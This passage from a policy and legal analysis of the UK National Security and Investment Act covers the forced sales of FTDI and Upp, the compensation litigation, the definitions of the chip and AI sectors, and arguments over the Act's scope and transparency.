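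This test is very hard for an owner to pass. The minister decides how much protection the country needs, and if that is as much as a sale would give, any lesser measure falls short almost by definition. In theory the court decides for itself whether the order is proportionate, not just whether the minister was rational. Butcher adopted an earlier judge's remark that the difference is "conceptually sound but in practice small". The company also used the same points to argue that the order was irrational, and that claim failed too.

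Judges have good reasons for restraint, since they have no expertise in how a hostile state might exploit a chip supplier and voters cannot remove them if they are wrong. But the court deferred to the minister's final view even though officials had dropped one risk and added another during the assessment, the Treasury disagreed with the result, and the company never saw all the evidence behind that view.

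### Who pays for a forced sale

An owner ordered to sell is in a weak position because bidders know it has to sell. Four months after the FTDI judgment, the Court of Appeal considered in *L1T FM Holdings* (2025) whether the state must compensate the owner for the lower price. The case concerned LetterOne, an investment group with Russian founders, which bought a dormant company for £100 in January 2021 and began turning it into Upp, a fibre broadband business in the east of England. LetterOne had met officials beforehand, and one said she "could not imagine" a minister calling in the investment for review.

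A minister called in LetterOne's purchase of Upp for review in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in December ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp. The stated risk was that the Russian state might pressure LetterOne's ultimate owners. Virgin Media O2 bought Upp in September 2023. LetterOne had by then invested £143.7 million and said it had to accept far less than its own estimate of Upp's value. It lost its High Court challenge in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another -v- Chancellor* (2024) and appealed only on compensation.

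LetterOne argued that paying compensation does not conflict with protecting national security, because the risk ends once the company has a new owner, whatever the old one receives. Its barrister said that paying full value would defeat the purpose of a law designed to redistribute wealth or take property from criminals, but not the purpose of this Act. LetterOne had done nothing wrong. It had also bought the company before the Act was in force, so it could not notify the deal voluntarily and get an answer.

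On 28 November 2025 the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. Lord Justice Singh assumed in LetterOne's favour that the order had taken its property. Human rights law then requires a reasonable relationship between the value of the property and what the owner receives, but it does not guarantee full market value in every case. LetterOne had sold on the open market, kept the proceeds, and could choose any buyer who did not pose a security risk. Parliament had included compensation schemes in other laws, such as the nationalisation of aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977, but not in this one. Singh thought the courts should allow Parliament a wide margin of judgement on this. Ministers can also give financial assistance under section 30 of the Act, but they had refused LetterOne's request and LetterOne had not challenged the refusal.

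Singh added that determining a fair market value would take a long time and might delay removing the risk. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, since a court could settle the value after the sale. The ruling depends mostly on deference to Parliament, which does not really address the argument that full payment would leave the country just as safe.

The Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear that question, according to its case page, *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026). At the hearing on 10 November, LetterOne argued that the government had unlawfully deprived it of Upp's market value, as reported in Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale*. The court had not ruled by late November. If LetterOne wins, forced sales could become expensive for the government.

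### The sale to Willow Vision

FTDI Holding's own sale took 21 months. The order required a draft sale plan, with a valuation and a list of assets, by 17 December 2024, and the government later moved that date to 17 January 2025. According to Caixin, the deadline for the sale was 7 February 2026. Yicai Global reported in *UK Deadline Triggers Forced Sale of Chinese Stake in Chipmaker FTDI* that this deadline passed without a completed sale. It is unclear whether the government formally extended it.

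Throughout this time, the Chinese funds owned most of FTDI. The order required regular compliance statements and provided for a trustee to monitor the company. Until the sale, officials were therefore relying on much the same kind of supervision that they had considered inadequate as a permanent remedy.

On 1 July 2026 the government approved a buyer, Willow Vision Limited, in a new final order. The conditions cover payments, communications between the parties and FTDI's activities after the sale, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026). The stated risk is that someone might use FTDI's "past ownership" to endanger infrastructure that contains its products. Ministers evidently did not think a change of owner would remove the risk by itself, although they had ordered the sale to deal with it. The government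 later varied the order and updated its notice on 5 August. It is unclear what the variation changed, or who owns Willow Vision.

The sale closed on 12 August 2026 for $250 million, plus a further sum that depends on FTDI's valuation in any later sale of the whole company. Electric Connector reported that FTDI Holding had received $170 million and that the other $80 million was due by 31 December. The old owners therefore still have a financial interest in how well FTDI does, which may be one reason the new order regulates payments and communications.

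Excluding the further sum, the price was about 40% below what the funds had paid. Some of that fall may reflect the market, since the funds had bought during a global chip shortage. Electric Connector, which had put 552 million yuan into its fund, wrote its investment down by 243 million yuan in 2025. In its filing, it reserved the right to take legal action against any government, institution or individual that had unlawfully harmed its interests during the forced sale.

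## Which chip and AI deals the Act catches, and whether its reach is right

The purchases of Newport Wafer Fab and FTDI both closed before buyers had any duty to notify the government. A buyer of either company today would almost certainly have to notify, because the mandatory sectors cover both chip factories and chip designers. Working out which sector applies is harder, since the original regulations split chips between two.

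### Chips under two headings

Computing hardware, one of the 17 sectors, covers processors and memory. The schedule on the UK government's legislation site lists central processing units, graphics processors, microcontrollers, systems on chip, field programmable gate arrays (chips customers can reconfigure after manufacture) and "a specialist processor for artificial intelligence applications". A company falls within the sector if it makes or packages these units or memory chips, or if it owns, creates, supplies or exploits related intellectual property. That property might be a design, an instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out) or the low-level code that controls the unit. The sector also includes services that keep such code secure.

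Other chips come under advanced materials, where semiconductors are one of 12 groups, alongside armour-grade steel and technical textiles. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* regulations cover compound semiconductor foundries, high-performance thermal cameras and neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware that imitates the structure of a brain. They also cover "chip and device fabrication" and chip design, with no minimum level of performance. The listed activities range from research to recycling, and "development" starts as early as design concepts.

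The advanced materials and computing hardware sectors overlap, and field programmable gate arrays and systems on chip appear in both. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance puts application-specific integrated circuits, chips built for one kind of job, under advanced materials and not under computing hardware. But many specialist AI processors, including Google's TPUs, are application-specific integrated circuits, and the computing hardware schedule lists AI processors by name. The unclear boundary seldom affects whether a buyer must file, because filing is mandatory in both sectors, but lawyers have to check both schedules.

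On 12 March 2026 the government announced that it would merge the two into a single semiconductor sector. The new sector would also cover advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together in one component, and more of the design process for processors and memory. Some of the 23 respondents who commented on the draft wanted it to leave out mature technology, but the government refused. In its formal response to the consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), it said the sector is "intentionally broad" because chips have military as well as civilian uses and other critical technologies depend on them. It also said that a narrower list of power electronics would leave significant gaps.

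BVCA (2025), the trade body for British private equity and venture capital, had suggested limiting the sector to compound semiconductors, design and intellectual property. That would have covered FTDI, but perhaps not Newport, which was making silicon chips when Nexperia bought it. The two forced sales give the government's broad definition some support, since neither company made advanced chips, but Newport's gives less because ministers worried about what the site might make later and who its neighbours were.

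### The AI definition, old and new

The 2021 regulations define artificial intelligence as technology for programming or training a device or software to pursue a specific objective by perceiving its environment through data, interpreting the data through automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and making recommendations, predictions or decisions. A company falls within the sector if it researches AI, or develops or produces anything that uses it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security.

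The three purposes narrow the definition less than they seem to. Under the guidance, speech recognition, image classification and machine inspection count as identification, and finding software vulnerabilities counts as cyber security. The sector will also include companies that do not think of themselves as AI companies, according to the guidance. A developer of large language models does not obviously work for any of the three purposes, but its buyer would be unwise not to file, because most such models can now find software flaws and many process speech and images.

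According to Ashurst's *Proposed updates to the UK National Security and Investment Act Regulations*, the government's July 2025 draft would instead leave out companies that only use off-the-shelf consumer AI internally, and focus on those that develop AI, improve it or materially change what it can do. It would also add companies that test AI systems for certain risks, including security failures and disinformation. Respondents objected that a business tool sold to accountants or lawyers is not a consumer product, so companies that use one might still be in scope.

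The government accepted much of this in March 2026. It said it would exclude licensed third-party systems, the use of non-consumer AI for routine business, and certain modifications and tests involved in routine deployment. That would leave only companies that create or modify the AI systems themselves, and some kinds of testing. The government said it would reconsider the scope of the testing covered. It did not announce the threshold based on computing power that some respondents had recommended.

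Suppose a company trains its own model to find signs of disease in heart scans. Under the old wording, a buyer taking more than 25% must file, because the company develops software that uses AI to identify objects in images. Under the new wording, the buyer probably still must file, because the company creates an AI system. If the company instead licenses the model and installs it in hospitals without developing it further, the answer may change. The old wording could still apply if the company builds the model into its own product, but the new exclusion for licensed systems should exempt the buyer from filing.

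The change may therefore disappoint some of the investors who asked for it. The BVCA complained that its members had to notify deals involving AI for bone marrow imaging, heart imaging and sepsis detection, while officials rejected filings on AI for monitoring dementia and Parkinson's disease as out of scope. Companies that sell imaging and sepsis detection tools usually develop their own AI. If the final text also drops the three purposes, companies that monitor dementia and Parkinson's could come into scope for the first time.

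None of this was yet law in the autumn of 2026. The UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* said the existing rules would apply until new regulations came into force, and promised to lay those regulations before Parliament later in the year. On 28 September RUSI's commentary still described the changes as subject to legislation, and no amending regulations appear to have followed by early December. Buyers must still use the 2021 definitions, even for deals the government has already said it regards as low risk.

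### Designs and know-how

The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was a licence for chip technology and did not involve the sale of a factory. In July 2022 they stopped Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company, from licensing vision-sensor technology from the University of Manchester. The sensors, called SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, process an image on the chip that captures it. The government was concerned that the technology had military as well as civilian uses and could help to build capabilities that threatened Britain.

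A month later they blocked the sale of Pulsic, a British company that makes software for laying out the circuits on a chip, to Super Orange HK Holding of Hong Kong. The concern was again dual use, because engineers could use the software to design chips for military equipment. Pulsic had no production line to move abroad, but the buyer would have gained a tool for improving other companies' chips.

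The Act evidently applies to buyers from allied countries, even when they are buying only a university's research. The University of Birmingham case of August 2026 led to a final order, though the buyer, Lace Lithography, is Norwegian. It was buying patent applications and know-how for chip lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer. The government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* also lists an order on the purchase of assets from the University of Southampton by Voyis Imaging, a Canadian company.

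The Manchester and Birmingham deals involved assets, so neither buyer had a duty to file. A university that licenses its research has to recognise the risk itself or hope that officials do not object later. It is odd that the buyer of a small company with one sensitive patent must wait for approval, while the buyer of the patent alone need not notify the government.

No final order appears to have concerned a company whose main business is developing AI models. None of the companies in the update log of the government's collection, which runs to April 2026, fits that description, although the log omits some orders. One possible reason is that Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014, and the UK government's guidance exempts purchases that old. Ministers may also have examined and cleared AI purchases without the public knowing, because they publish notices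 only of final orders.

### The case that the Act is too broad

Investors object mainly to the volume of paperwork. Filings are at a record level, and ministers clear more than 95% of the notified deals they review without calling them in. The BVCA argued in its letter that the Act was catching many benign investments. A young company waiting for venture capital may run short of cash during a 30-working-day review and, in the worst case, collapse. The BVCA estimated that a complex case takes 20 to 40 hours of legal work, and much more after a call-in.

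The filings may be worthwhile even though there are few final orders. Any screening system has to look at many harmless deals to find a few risky ones, and some buyers may drop or restructure a deal because they know they will have to file. The better test is whether officials would have found the risky deals without the filings. The FTDI case suggests that they might not have, or not in time, since the Investment Security Unit at first overlooked that purchase even though it was on the public company register. A filing before completion would have avoided a forced sale at a large loss.

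That argument supports mandatory filing in general. It does little for filings on software that detects sepsis.

The government replies that it clears most deals within 30 working days and is removing low-risk cases. Besides the AI exclusions, it plans to exempt the appointment of liquidators and some internal reorganisations, in which shares move between companies with the same ultimate owner. In March 2026, the law firm Akin's *UK Expands NSIA Mandatory Regime to Cover Water Sector* (2026) noted that the government had given no further details of either exemption.

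Even so, the total number of mandatory filings may not fall. The government estimated that its July 2025 proposals would lead to between 10 fewer and 35 more a year, with a midpoint of about 10 more, which is less than 1% of the 2025-26 total. The later AI exclusions should lower the figure slightly, while the new water sector and the wider treatment of data centres should raise it.

A more ambitious idea is to treat trusted investors differently. In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee proposed a fast track for investors from allied countries. The BVCA had asked for something similar a month earlier, citing the American system, which relaxes some rules for "excepted investors" from a few friendly states. The government's March 2026 package did not include a fast track. The law firm Bristows' *Changes announced to the UK FDI mandatory notification regime* reported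 that some investors still wanted one, either for buyers ministers had already cleared or for those from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

The BVCA also points out that the United States receives far fewer filings. Much of the difference must arise because American screening applies only to foreign buyers, while most UK filings come from acquirers with links to Britain. Relief for British investors would therefore cut the paperwork far more than relief for Americans or Canadians.

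An exemption would also carry a risk, because deals by British-linked buyers lead to final orders too. Ministers could still call in an exempt deal, but only if they heard of it. A buyer's nationality can also be misleading, as it was with FTDI Holding, a British company with Chinese owners. A fast track with a short form and a full list of ultimate owners would solve most of these problems, and seems better than an outright exemption. Officials would still see every deal, and harmless buyers would wait days instead of weeks.

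### What the Act misses

The opposite complaint is that the Act does not reach some of the most important technology. Imagination Technologies, based in Hertfordshire, designs graphics processors that other companies build into their chips. Canyon Bridge, an investment firm backed mainly by the Chinese state-owned investor China Reform, bought the company in 2017 for £550 million. In 2020 China Reform tried to put its own directors on the board but dropped the attempt after British politicians objected. Imagination's then chief executive, Ron Black, left during the dispute, and MPs were still taking evidence from him about the case in May 2026.

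Imagination was sold three years before the look-back date, so ministers cannot order its owners to sell as they ordered FTDI's owners to, even though Imagination's designs are much closer to AI hardware than FTDI's USB chips are. The owners already hold the whole company, so they have no further share threshold to cross.

Ministers still have some powers here. A new buyer of Imagination would have to notify the government. If Imagination licensed its designs to another company, that might count as a gain of control over an asset, as the Manchester licence did, and ministers could then call it in. Export controls apply to some semiconductor technology whoever owns the company. But none of these powers covers an existing owner who directs the company from within.

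Parliament could move the look-back date earlier to cover such cases, but that would expose every purchase since the new date to a forced sale, including many that the government welcomed at the time. A company that bought in 2017 would have a much stronger case than LetterOne for complaining about its losses. A separate law about one company would be more transparent, though it would also frighten investors.

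The Act has other gaps, such as not requiring buyers to report a small stake that gives them material influence over an AI laboratory. Hiring a laboratory's researchers may involve no trigger event, even if they accounted for most of its value.

The Act's largest limit is that, by design, it lets ministers intervene only when someone gains control of a company or an asset. It has no general rules about how a company trains an AI model, what tests it runs, or to whom it releases the model. If a British-owned laboratory trained a dangerous model with its own money, ministers would have no purchase to review. Conditions in a final order could restrict what an AI company does after a takeover, but they would bind only the parties to that deal.

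The Act's reach over computing power is slightly less clear. Equipment counts as an asset, so ministers could in principle call in a large purchase of AI processors for a British data centre. The buyer would not have to notify them, however, and the Act sets no limit on how many processors anyone may own. The planned changes would add all third-party-operated data centres, whatever their size, to the mandatory sectors. The buyer of a company that runs one would then have to notify the government, but a customer who rents thousands of its processors to train a model would not.

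Including AI among the Act's 17 sectors gives ministers a say in who owns AI companies, but not control over the technology itself. It would be unfair to call this limit a failure, since Parliament passed a law about acquisitions.

### Why the decisions are hard to predict

Both sides have trouble judging the Act because the published reasons for decisions are short, as they were for Newport and FTDI. The BVCA reported that investors see the Investment Security Unit as a "black box" because buyers have no named case handler during the first review and often hear nothing until the decision.

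Clearances leave a bigger gap in the public record. According to Ashurst, ministers ended 35 full assessments in 2024-25 with a final notification, which clears the deal, and 17 with a final order. Only the orders led to published notices, so two thirds of these decisions left no public explanation. Investors can read about the deals ministers acted on but not about the similar deals they cleared, though the cleared deals would be a more useful guide for most buyers.

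The case for secrecy is strong where publishing the reasons for a decision would reveal which infrastructure is vulnerable, what technology the armed forces depend on, or how British intelligence learned about a buyer. Even vague accounts can help a hostile state that is able to compare several of them. The companies also hand over confidential plans and have their own interest in keeping a clearance private. The judges in the FTDI case accepted that secrecy was needed.

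These reasons do not justify saying nothing about cleared deals as a group. The government could publish anonymous summaries. For example, it could report that it cleared a foreign purchase of a company making mature chips because the company had several British competitors and no defence customers. The BVCA made a similar proposal for regular practice notes like those other regulators issue.

Some evidence suggests that investors understand the system better than they did. In the 2025 consultation, 78% of respondents said they understood what made a call-in or a final order more likely, up from 63% in 2023. But the 78% figure comes from only 36 responses, and 39% of those came from law firms, which advise on the Act and are less likely than others to find it confusing.

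Dan Spacie's RUSI commentary attributes the uncertainty to possible changes in which capabilities a government thinks Britain must control, particularly as concern grows about dependence on American technology. The same three worries recur in ministers' decisions: disruption to infrastructure, damage to British defence capabilities, and the transfer of technology to an adversary. Longer notices would not tell a buyer in 2026 what ministers will consider strategic in 2029, and a chip or AI company can change its products several times in those three years.
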